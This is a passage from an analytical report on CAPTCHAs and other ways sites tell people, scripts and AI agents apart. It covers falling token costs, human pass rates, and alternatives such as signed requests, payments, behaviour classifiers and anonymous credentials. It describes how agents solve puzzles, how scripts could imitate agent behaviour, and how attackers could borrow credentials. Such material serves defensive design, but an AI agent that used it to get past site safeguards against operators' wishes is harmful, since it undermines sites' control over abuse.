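In a second trial, eight participants without that background each tried one puzzle of every type, and together they passed 85.2%. Two participants aged between 10 and 20 with a primary-school education scored 88.9% each. The oldest, in their eighties, scored 66.7%. Eight people are too few to estimate the rate for any age group, but a site that serves older people has reason to expect a false rejection rate well above the 1% that the headline figure implies. Deployed CAPTCHAs already reject many people. In a 2023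 comparison that 爱范儿 cites, people solved 50–85% of the puzzles and bots solved 85–100%.

The animated puzzles are also large downloads. Ten types use moving images, and the largest, a jigsaw made of moving dots, averages 9.2 megabytes. On a connection of five megabits per second, a visitor would wait about 15 seconds for it to download before starting. If each challenge in the first six hours of Anubis on Tumbleson's site had been one of these jigsaws, the server would have sent 4.5 terabytes.

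Every Next-Gen type relies on sight, and many also require steady or quick hand movements. Neither human trial reports on participants with disabilities. The team acknowledges that CAPTCHAs can burden disabled people disproportionately and suggests offering alternatives that use other senses. Audio is the obvious alternative for blind visitors, though Chong warns that overlapping voices are harder for people listening in a second language. Agents could also choose the audio version, and Gemini 3 Flash would pass Chong's hardest one in about two attempts.

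## How quickly do better models and cheaper tokens wear a test out?

In early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash cost about 46 cents per pass on the Next-Gen puzzles. An operator who relies on a figure like that has to know how long it will hold, because newer models solve old puzzles in fewer attempts and often cost less per token than older models of the same ability.

### How fast the price falls

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated this decline for the research group Epoch AI. For five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, they calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different times over the past three years. That cost fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology,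 a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% in January 2025 at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

An attacker likewise looks for the cheapest model that is right often enough. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, writing as Mira, objected that real work costs much more than a benchmark answer because somebody has to check the result. An attacker solving a puzzle avoids that cost because the website checks every answer.

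The rate varies by task and by how long models have been able to do it. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of that score is falling 75-fold a year, but two years later it is falling only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

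Other estimates are lower. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the best-value models between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. They attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

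Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index that holds models' capability constant, as statisticians do for computers. The index fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last seven months. But it averages over the models on sale, while an attacker can choose the cheapest. It also prices tokens, so it misses any saving from a model that needs fewer of them. Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, but the data were too thin to show whether that price rose or fell.

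### From a price trend to a lifetime

Suppose a puzzle costs c₀ today and stops deterring abuse once it costs less than c*. It lasts

T = ln(c₀/c*) / ln g

years, where g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. At 13-fold a year, the cost halves about every 3.2 months. A 10-cent puzzle costs about 0.8 cents after one year and 0.06 cents after two. If one cent is the least that deters the abuse, the puzzle lasts about 11 months.

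| Basis for the rate | Annual fall | 10-cent puzzle after one year | Time until it costs 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, average price per token at constant capability | 1.7-fold | 6 cents | 54 months |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after models first reach a score | 4.7-fold | 2.1 cents | 18 months |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 0.8 cents | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest GPQA Diamond scores | 31-fold | 0.3 cents | 8 months |
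| Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 75-fold | 0.13 cents | 6 months |

The cost of solving falls fastest for the hardest puzzles that agents can solve at all, which are the ones an operator will be tempted to use to make solving expensive. If the yearly fall slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, a 10-cent puzzle of this kind will cost about 0.3 cents after one year and 0.03 cents after two.

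An attacker who can hire a person to solve the puzzle for 0.4 cents won't pay 10 cents to use a model, so cheaper tokens make no difference until the model costs less than the person. If the model's cost falls 13-fold a year, that takes about 15 months, or about 21 months if the worker charges 0.1 cents, roughly the lowest price since 2010. After that, human wages no longer set a minimum cost for passing the test.

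Honest agents may not save as much. Zhu found that a given model's list price fell only about 7% a year, so nearly all the savings came from new models. After a year, an honest agent whose owner keeps the same model would pay about 9 cents for the 10-cent puzzle, while an attacker who switches to the cheapest adequate model would pay 0.8 cents.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, shows a similar difference. On questions that both older and newer models answered correctly, the median correct answer cost 5.2 cents from models released before 2026 and 3.9 cents from those released since July 2026. The cost of a correct answer to any single question rose, because answers grew longer faster than tokens got cheaper, but the cost of reaching a given total score fell sharply. Progress therefore helps the cheapest solver much more than the typical one.

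### Why the generation ratio hides the problem

A server might spend one cent generating a puzzle with a language model, and a client ten cents solving it. If both costs fall 13-fold a year, then two years later the server pays about 0.006 cents and the client about 0.06. The generation ratio is still ten, so the server is no more likely to exhaust its budget than before, but a scraper who once paid $10,000 for 100,000 passes now pays about $59.

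For puzzles made from templates, the ratio of the client's cost to the server's falls over time, because the server uses an ordinary processor, whose price falls more slowly than that of tokens. At 50 cents per million tokens, Xu and Li's receptor-style puzzles cost a client about 180,000 times what they cost the server. If the server's cost stayed the same and the client's fell 13-fold a year, the ratio would still exceed 1,000 after two years, and the client would be paying 0.0005 cents per puzzle.

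### Raising the difficulty to keep pace

To keep charging 10 cents, the operator has to demand 13 times as much work after one year and 169 times as much after two. The extra work also takes time. At 100 tokens a second, a client needs just under eight minutes to write the 46,000 tokens that DeepSeek R1 used per correct answer on the hardest reasoning gates. The harder test needed a year later would take about 100 minutes, and the one needed after two years would take nearly 22 hours.

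This assumes that models write at a constant speed. Xu and colleagues put the usual speed at 50 to 200 tokens a second. Brooks Review's *LLM vIPD* (2026) reports that Qwen3.7 Max reached 201 tokens a second in August 2026, about three times the speed of Claude Fable 5. These figures compare models and don't show a trend over time. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's total capacity to run models for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Much of that capacity probably went to serving more requests, because Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in about the same period. Even if every client's model had become 4.6 times faster, that change would be much smaller than a 13-fold drop in cost.

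A second assumption is that solving gets cheaper only because tokens get cheaper. If a new model also needs fewer tokens for the old puzzle, the new puzzle still only has to take enough tokens to cost 10 cents at the new price, so the operator doesn't have to multiply the client's tokens by 13. Zhu found that the price of the cheapest token from a model above the 75th percentile of capability fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, each year's puzzle would need about 2.3 times as many tokens as the last.

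| Assumption | Time today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, tokens 13 times cheaper each year | 8 min | 100 min | 22 h |
| Models 4.6 times faster each year, tokens 13 times cheaper | 8 min | 22 min | 61 min |
| Constant speed, tokens 2.3 times cheaper each year | 8 min | 18 min | 41 min |

The wait could also be shorter because some of the fall in price comes from smaller models, which generate tokens faster. In Erdil's formula for chip time, a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the time per token.

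Even 18 minutes is a long time for someone who has asked an agent to look up a train fare. It matters little to a scraper that collects pages overnight, since it can work on hundreds of puzzles at once. R1's 46,000 tokens also appear to cover about nine attempts at 5,000 tokens each, and a client that runs them in parallel on separate connections finishes in under a minute.

A deadline makes it even harder to keep a test expensive, because it limits how many tokens a model can write. aCAPTCHA allows 15 seconds per round, in which a model at 100 tokens a second writes at most 1,500 tokens, costing 1.5 cents at $10 per million. If tokens become 13 times cheaper over a year and models get no faster, the maximum cost per round falls to about 0.12 cents. An operator who sets a deadline short enough to exclude people can therefore make solvers pay only a small amount for writing.

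Reading is faster, since a model takes in a long text in about a second. The median token price fell from about $30 per million to under 50 cents in the three years to early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). At 50 cents, 10 cents pays for reading 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, the length of a long novel. After another 13-fold fall, a text would have to be 2.6 million tokens long to cost 10 cents to read. Xu and colleagues note that current models can hold between 128,000 and a million tokens at once, so a text that long wouldn't fit. A client could also search the text for the relevant pages and pay to read only those.

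Operators can also add work by setting more puzzles of the same kind. An agent that solves each puzzle correctly 96.5% of the time has a 63% chance of getting 13 right in a row, but it would almost never get 169 right in a row. Allowing some mistakes lets the honest agent pass more often, though it still has to pay for all 169 puzzles.

### How earlier CAPTCHAs fell

Older tests failed once someone built a program that could solve them, well before token prices mattered. In 2003, the year von Ahn and colleagues defined the CAPTCHA, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published a program that read most of the distorted words on Yahoo's sign-up page. Picture grids and more heavily distorted text followed.

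| Year | Puzzle | Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Yahoo's distorted words | Mori and Malik's program | 92% |
| 2016 | Google's picture grids | Deep-learning attack by Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis | 71% |
| 2017 | Google's distorted text | Vision model by George and colleagues | 67% |
| 2024 | Google's picture grids | Image-recognition model by Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer | 100% |
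| 2025 | Open CaptchaWorld's interactive puzzles | Best AI agent | about 40% |
| Early 2026 | Bingo puzzles from the same collection | Leading AI models | 80–90% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the puzzles and the number of attempts differed. But the table shows that a high success rate didn't immediately put a test out of use. Distorted words remained common for more than a decade after 2003. Operators added noise and distortion, and @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか?* (2026) notes that many of the resulting images were hard for people to read too. Attackers usually found it cheaper to hire people than to keep rewriting their software. So how long these tests lasted depended more on what an attack cost than on whether one existed.

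Open CaptchaWorld's interactive puzzles wore out much faster. Within about a year, models were solving most of the bingo puzzles. Nobody had to write a special program for them, because the models people already used for other work had improved. Google had already stopped relying on puzzles in the 2018 version of reCAPTCHA, and Cloudflare did the same with Turnstile in 2022. Both systems score a visitor's behaviour instead.

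@IT also quotes Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, as saying that any task with a right answer will sooner or later become a target for automation. Browserbase has an interest in saying this because it promotes a rival way of admitting agents, but the record since 2003 supports the claim.

People can also lose the ability a test depends on. In an experiment Epoch AI published in December 2026, American adults correctly identified pictures made by early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For image models released since 2025, they managed 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A test that asked visitors whether a picture was AI-generated would now reject nearly half of the people who took it.

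### Which gaps widen and which close

Xu and colleagues argue that tests like theirs get stronger with time because models gain speed and longer memories while people read no faster. This is very likely right for a person without help. The cost gap also widens. A person's time on the receptor puzzle is worth nearly fifty times the agent's bill, and if that bill fell 13-fold in a year, the ratio would rise to more than 600.

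The agent's speed advantage is less certain, because newer models often reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, partly because the models generated more tokens. An agent built on such a model could miss a 15-second deadline that an older one met, unless its owner limited its reasoning.

A person with a chatbot benefits from faster models almost as much as an agent does. An operator could shorten the deadline as models get faster, but that would shut out honest agents with slow connections or slow models.

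The same progress works against operators of tests meant to admit people. On the Next-Gen puzzles, a person's time cost less than a third as much as a pass by Gemini 3 Flash. If the model's cost falls 13-fold a year, it would match the person's in six months, or in eight at the 7-fold rate of the slowest games. The model would then be the cheaper solver by about October 2026. This prediction is untested, and the date may be too early because many of the puzzles also depend on dragging and timing, which Roodman and Bye's benchmarks don't measure.

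The gap between small and large models is closing for any fixed puzzle. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. Tom's Hardware put mid-priced models at 90% of a top model's capability for a sixth of the cost. In Brooks Review's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 on a general index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. The DeepSeek model wrote more than twice as many tokens per task, but its output cost about 2 cents, compared with $1.61 for Fable's. A marketplace that used a fixed puzzle to check for an expensive model would soon admit the cheap one too.

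An operator can reopen the gap with harder questions, since the last few points of performance remain expensive. On *Razavi-Bench*, models could score about 88% for less than $3 in total for its 150 answers, and about 95% for about $8. The top score, 3.5 points higher, cost another $20. But every honest agent with an ordinary model would also fail puzzles that hard, and the puzzles would stay expensive only until the next generation of cheaper models could solve them.

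Cheaper tokens don't change how many answers it takes for a script to become cheaper than a model. In the example of the 40 report templates, a script with $16 worth of rules became cheaper than a small model after about 19,000 answers. If tokens get 13 times cheaper, the rules cost $1.23, but the small model's answers get 13 times cheaper too, so the attacker still breaks even after about 19,000 answers. The operator's cost of replacing the templates also falls, from $8 to about 60 cents a set.

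More capable models could change the balance between solvers and test makers. They may write rules that still work when the template changes, or notice a shortcut for a whole family of puzzles. They can also help test makers write more varied templates. Nobody has measured which side gains more. Solvers have already won where the puzzle itself is a calculation, as when a language model wrote its own solver for the Anubis hash puzzle.

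### Renewing the puzzles

A site that replaces its puzzles every week may not need any of them to last a year. Frequent replacement worked for a long time against special-purpose software, and it still works to some extent against trained models, whose gains on one puzzle type carry over only partly to new types.

A general-purpose model, however, can attempt a new type of puzzle on the day it appears, so the puzzle can remain effective only until the release of a model that can solve it. Performance can jump suddenly between releases. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the score on one set of CAPTCHAs rose from 11% to 67%. The operator can't know in advance which release will be able to solve the puzzle, and may not notice when it comes out.

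New instances of a known task type are nearly free, because a program can generate them. New types need a designer, and each has to be hard for current models and easy for people. As models improve, fewer ideas will meet both conditions. If each idea costs $100 to build and test, a usable type costs $200 when half the ideas pass and $2,500 when one in 25 passes.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that tests of AI ability have the same problem, because the cost of writing questions that still separate the best models rises ever more steeply as models improve, and the experts who can write them need years of training. Puzzles for ordinary visitors don't require experts, but people still have to try them out. Having a language model invent new puzzle types saves the designer's wages, but an attacker can rent the same model to solve them.

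Companies that run puzzles for many sites can spread the cost of renewing them, and Xu and colleagues propose such a central service for aCAPTCHA. But attackers could spread their costs too, because one solver would work on every site that used the service. A small site with its own unusual puzzle may be safer because few attackers would bother with it.

Renewing the test helps a service that admits only agents more than one that admits only people. On an agent-only service, a new template stops prepared scripts until somebody rewrites them, while an honest agent reads it as easily as the old one. On a people-only site, a new template stops trained solvers for a while, but a general-purpose agent can read the new instructions just as a person does.

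## What do signatures, payment and behaviour signals show that a cost test does not?

Instead of continually renewing its puzzles, a site can check who signed a request, charge money, watch how a client behaves, or ask for a credential. These methods don't depend on solving anything, but better and cheaper models weaken some of them much more than others.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth lets the company that runs an agent sign the agent's requests. @IT reported in June 2026 that Browserbase and Cloudflare are promoting it, and that Browserbase argues sites should ask whether a visitor can be trusted instead of whether it is human. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September draft of the standard.

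The company creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign the name of the site it is visiting, the public key's address, and the signature's creation and expiry times. The site fetches the public key from that address, checks the signature and stores the key for later requests. It can then limit, admit or block requests that carry that address.

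A valid signature shows that somebody holding a key from that address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a model is involved. Xu and Li point out that a script can use an agent's authenticated identity. A company that signs for thousands of customers would sign a ticket reseller's requests the same way as everyone else's. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, to protect privacy.

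New identities are also easy to create. Two of the draft's three ways of publishing keys allow many addresses on one domain. If a site gave each new address 100 free pages, the owner of a single domain could publish 10,000 key files and read a million pages. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address for another, and say that the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. The protocol therefore helps a site admit agents it already trusts. A site can learn nothing from a missing signature, since most requests are unsigned.

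Cheaper tokens don't make a signature easier to obtain, because a client needs the key. Copying is a bigger risk, because a signature that covers only the site's name works for any page there until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Better models might also help attackers steal keys. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key, so a site may accept signatures made with it until the site's stored copy of the public key expires.

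### Payment

A site can also charge money. Browser Use has retired its sign-up puzzle and now accepts x402 payments from agents. x402 is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The server answers a request with a price, and the client's software repeats the request with a payment in digital currency attached. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl service uses the same code to charge crawlers a price that the site sets.

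Passing the receptor puzzle a million times costs clients about $16,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, all of which goes to the company that sells the model. If the site charged 1.6 cents per visit instead, it would collect that money and no longer need to estimate the cost of the cheapest solver. A puzzle that costs 10 cents to solve may cost 0.8 cents a year later, while a charge stays the same unless the site changes it.

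Payment also makes it easier to charge for each operation. In the forum example, an honest agent that wrote two posts spent fifty times as much per post as a spammer who used all 100 posts on a pass. A charge of $0.0003 per post would be the same for both. It would deter the link spammer, who gains only $0.0002 per post, but not the ticket spammer, who gains a cent. An honest agent could write 1,000 posts for 30 cents without stopping to solve anything.

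A site can refund a payment, unlike the tokens a client spends on a puzzle. If it took a 10-cent deposit and refunded clients that behaved well, honest visitors would end up paying almost nothing. But the site would need to recognise abuse afterwards, and clients would have to trust it to pay them back.

Payment doesn't identify anybody, since a person, a script and an agent all pay the same price. It also requires a wallet or an account, which somebody following a link to a news article may not have. Card payments usually carry a fixed fee far above one cent, so small charges need digital currency or a prepaid balance.

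Cheaper models can weaken a charge by making abuse more profitable. Suppose a spammer earns 0.5 cents per message and spends 0.4 cents on a model to write it. A charge of 0.2 cents per message makes this unprofitable. If the writing becomes 13 times cheaper, at about 0.03 cents, the spammer can pay a charge of up to about 0.47 cents without losing money. The site would have to more than double its charge to stop the spam, but this would not make anyone wait longer.

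### Behaviour

A site can also look at how a client moves through its pages. Besides their reading puzzles, Xu and Li tested whether behaviour separates people, scripts and agents. They used a copy of a shopping site and three tasks: put two specified Wi-Fi adapters in the cart, choose a USB drive within a budget, and choose two wireless mice.

Twelve people did each task twice on their own devices, for 72 visits. Six kinds of script made 432 visits, and three kinds of agent, all running on models from one OpenAI family, made 216, for a total of 720. One kind of script posed as a person by using real mouse and keyboard input, and two posed as agents by using agents' browser tools.

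Network software did little to tell scripts from agents, because those that used the same tools left identical traces. Timing differed more, with a median pause between requests of 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for scripts. Xu and Li consider these timings unreliable because a client can easily change them. Faster models would probably also shorten the agents' pauses.

Xu and Li then reduced each visit to 40 features, such as window size, number of clicks, pointer movements and the order of actions, and trained four standard classifiers on them. They left out the 72 visits by a script that never loaded pages in a browser. Each classifier was trained on two tasks and tested on visits from the third. The human test visits also came from people who were not among the eight participants used for training.

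| Classifier | Correct, out of 600 | Scripts taken for agents | Agents taken for scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 600 | 0 of 360 | 0 of 216 |
| XGBoost | 593 | 0 of 360 | 7 of 216 |
| Support vector machine | 554 | 46 of 360 | 0 of 216 |
| Logistic regression | 553 | 47 of 360 | 0 of 216 |

The average accuracy was 95.8%. All four classifiers recognised every human visit, but there were only 24 human visits, from four people. Even if the visits were independent, the false rejection rate could be as high as about 12%. Each person's six visits probably resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

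The scripts and agents in the test also used the same software as those in the training data, so the experiment didn't show how a classifier would handle agents that use different software. Even a new task could lead to errors. All 47 of logistic regression's mistakes came from the task with the wireless mice, where it misclassified 39% of the scripts as agents. Random forest made no mistakes, but a site would have to choose its classifier before knowing which one works best on its own visitors.

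Some of the success may come from the set-up, because people used their own browsers while the automated clients started with fresh profiles. Xu and Li call their dataset limited and recommend a larger study. They also warn that a script that imitated an agent's behaviour would get a high score without using a model.

Commercial products rely on similar signals. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five: Google's reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro, Cloudflare Turnstile and Roundtable's Proof of Human. Roundtable's founders wrote the paper. They tested each product in 150 sessions, using ordinary scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents on five tasks, such as a sign-up form and a product review.

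The products detected between 33% and 87% of the sessions, and Roundtable's had the highest rate. The three that analyse behaviour as well as the device detected more than the two that look mainly at the device and network. These rates combine all three kinds of automated client, so they don't show how well each product detects agents. Roundtable counted a session as detected when hCaptcha showed a puzzle and the agent didn't complete it, although most agents that tried the puzzle solved it easily.

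Roundtable didn't measure how often the products mistake people for bots. A product that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%, so the ranking can't show which product a site should buy. The automated clients ran with their default settings, and Roundtable expects that a determined attacker could evade detection more often by varying an agent's behaviour.

Better models will probably weaken behaviour signals the most. An agent can learn to move a mouse less precisely, and a language model can write a script that does the same. A site can retrain its classifier in response, but it needs recent examples whose source it knows.

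### Credentials and lending

Credentials are meant to limit how much one client can do. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one digital credential. The holder can then prove to a site that they are a person without revealing who they are. The site sees a pseudonym that works only on that site, so it can stop the holder from opening a second account. It can't link the pseudonym to the holder's activity elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.

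The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer might therefore check a document or ask the applicant to appear in person. Cheaper tokens don't help an attacker pass either of those checks, but they do help with remote ones, and the proposal advises institutions to reconsider how much they trust selfies as proof of identity.

How well anonymous credentials work depends on their issuers. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* notes that an issuer typically checks the user's identity in a way that isn't anonymous, so people without suitable documents may be unable to get a credential. A corrupt issuer could give credentials to people who don't exist. Having several issuers would give people more choice, but one person could then hold a credential from each, and a site that accepted them all would have to allow for that.

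Holders can also lend or sell their credentials. The site would still receive a valid pseudonym, and the privacy protection prevents it from comparing that pseudonym's activity with the holder's activity on other sites. Pomcor's *Credential Sharing* discusses two remedies that the cryptographer Anna Lysyanskaya suggested. The first is to limit how often a credential can be used, though Pomcor thinks few web services could do this, since a newspaper subscription, for example, usually allows unlimited reading. The second is to bind the credential to a biometric, such as a fingerprint, which the site would check and then discard.

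Where a limit is practical, it also caps what a borrowed credential is worth. If a forum allows each holder 100 posts a day, or 36,500 a year, the link spammer, who gains $0.0002 per post, would pay up to $7.30 a year to borrow one. With a limit of ten posts a day, that falls to 73 cents, and few people would lend their credential for so little. The ticket spammer would still gain up to $36.50 a year under the lower limit. Borrowing a credential is another charge for the spammer, but its price depends on what lenders will accept, which doesn't fall with the price of tokens.

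Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* describes a token that is less useful to lend. It works for only one request at a time, so a hundred borrowers would have to take turns, and the issuer can revoke it by refusing to return it after use. Cloudflare and Google were exploring such tokens as a way to limit the request rates of AI agents.

### Rate limits without identity

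In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was working with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify on a related system, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that a site facing bulk abuse doesn't need to know who its visitors are, as long as each one stays within a limit. The limit has to be tied to something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription, so that attackers can't keep making new identities.

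A VPN provider, for example, could vouch for its subscribers by giving them anonymous tokens. When a subscriber visits another site, the browser exchanges a token for a credential with a hidden counter. The site can raise the counter after good behaviour and lower it after bad, but it learns only whether the count is within a set limit. An agent can use its user's credential, which makes the user accountable for what the agent does, or the company that runs the agent can vouch for it.

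Mozilla points out that a paid subscription costs attackers and real users the same. The 2024 proposal lists subscriptions among barriers that often exclude people, compromise privacy or fail to stop capable AI. A subscription can limit an attacker's volume, but it doesn't show that a person is present.

PACT also has a cheapest-solver problem. To protect privacy, it hides from the site which organisation vouched for a visitor, so every newcomer must start with the same allowance. Mozilla says this allowance should suit the weakest organisation on the site's list. If the list includes a free service where a fake account costs five cents, attackers will go there. With a starting allowance of 100 requests, they would pay 0.05 cents per request, however hard it is to get a token from the other organisations. *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026), a critical blog post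 on rud.is, predicts that attackers will collect tokens in bulk. It warns that the remedy would be to have hardware makers vouch for devices, which could give a few companies control over access to the web.

### A charge for clients with no credential

Some honest clients will have no credential to show, such as a new agent from a small developer or a person using a private browser window. Mozilla would let them get a first credential through existing methods, including CAPTCHAs. But it also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do, so a CAPTCHA used this way can only make a credential take time or money to get.

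A puzzle suits the role of an alternative way in because the client doesn't need an account, a wallet or an issuer. Suppose each pass allows ten requests, and the cheapest way to get one is to pay a human solver one cent. A crawler that wants a million pages would pay $1,000, while a visitor who reads five pages would solve one puzzle. If the puzzle were an ordinary CAPTCHA that costs 0.1 cents to solve, the crawler would pay $100. With Anubis's default hash puzzle, it would pay about two cents for all 100,000 passes. The operator would have to keep the allowance small and lower it as solving gets cheaper. Because an attacker can choose to solve the puzzle, its price also limits what the other barriers can cost them.

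A reading puzzle gives a service that wants only agents evidence that a signature, payment or credential can't. A script can sign requests, pay and carry somebody's credential, but it needs at least a small language model to answer the puzzle, unless it has learned the puzzle's templates.

### Combining the evidence in one score

Xu and Li call their combined 0-to-100 score AgentScore. A client earns the full 100 by presenting a verified signature or passing a puzzle. A client that does neither gets a score based on its behaviour, or no score if the service has seen too little of that behaviour.

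The service sets a minimum score for each operation, perhaps low for reading and high for posting, and also applies its usual account permissions. If a client's score is too low, the service can give it a puzzle or add a small page component that collects more evidence.

This spares most honest agents the puzzle, but gives a script two chances to get in. In the earlier example, 900 scripts and 100 agents arrive, a tenth of the scripts rent a model, and 126 scripts and 95 agents pass the puzzle. Suppose the service also uses a behaviour classifier that, like logistic regression in Xu and Li's experiment, mistakes 13% of scripts for agents and recognises every agent. If the errors of the two tests are independent, the results are as follows.

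| Rule | Agents admitted | Scripts admitted | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle only | 95 | 126 | 43% |
| Behaviour only | 100 | 118 | 46% |
| Either one is enough, as in AgentScore | 100 | 227 | 31% |
| Both required | 95 | 16 | 85% |

A service that mainly wants to keep scripts out would do better to require both a solved puzzle and a passing classifier score, though every agent would then have to solve a puzzle. Xu and Li tested the puzzles and the classifiers separately but didn't test the combined score.

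The 85% figure also depends on the puzzle result and the behaviour signal being independent. A script's owner who already rents a model to solve the puzzle could let it choose what to click too, and the client's behaviour would then look like an agent's.
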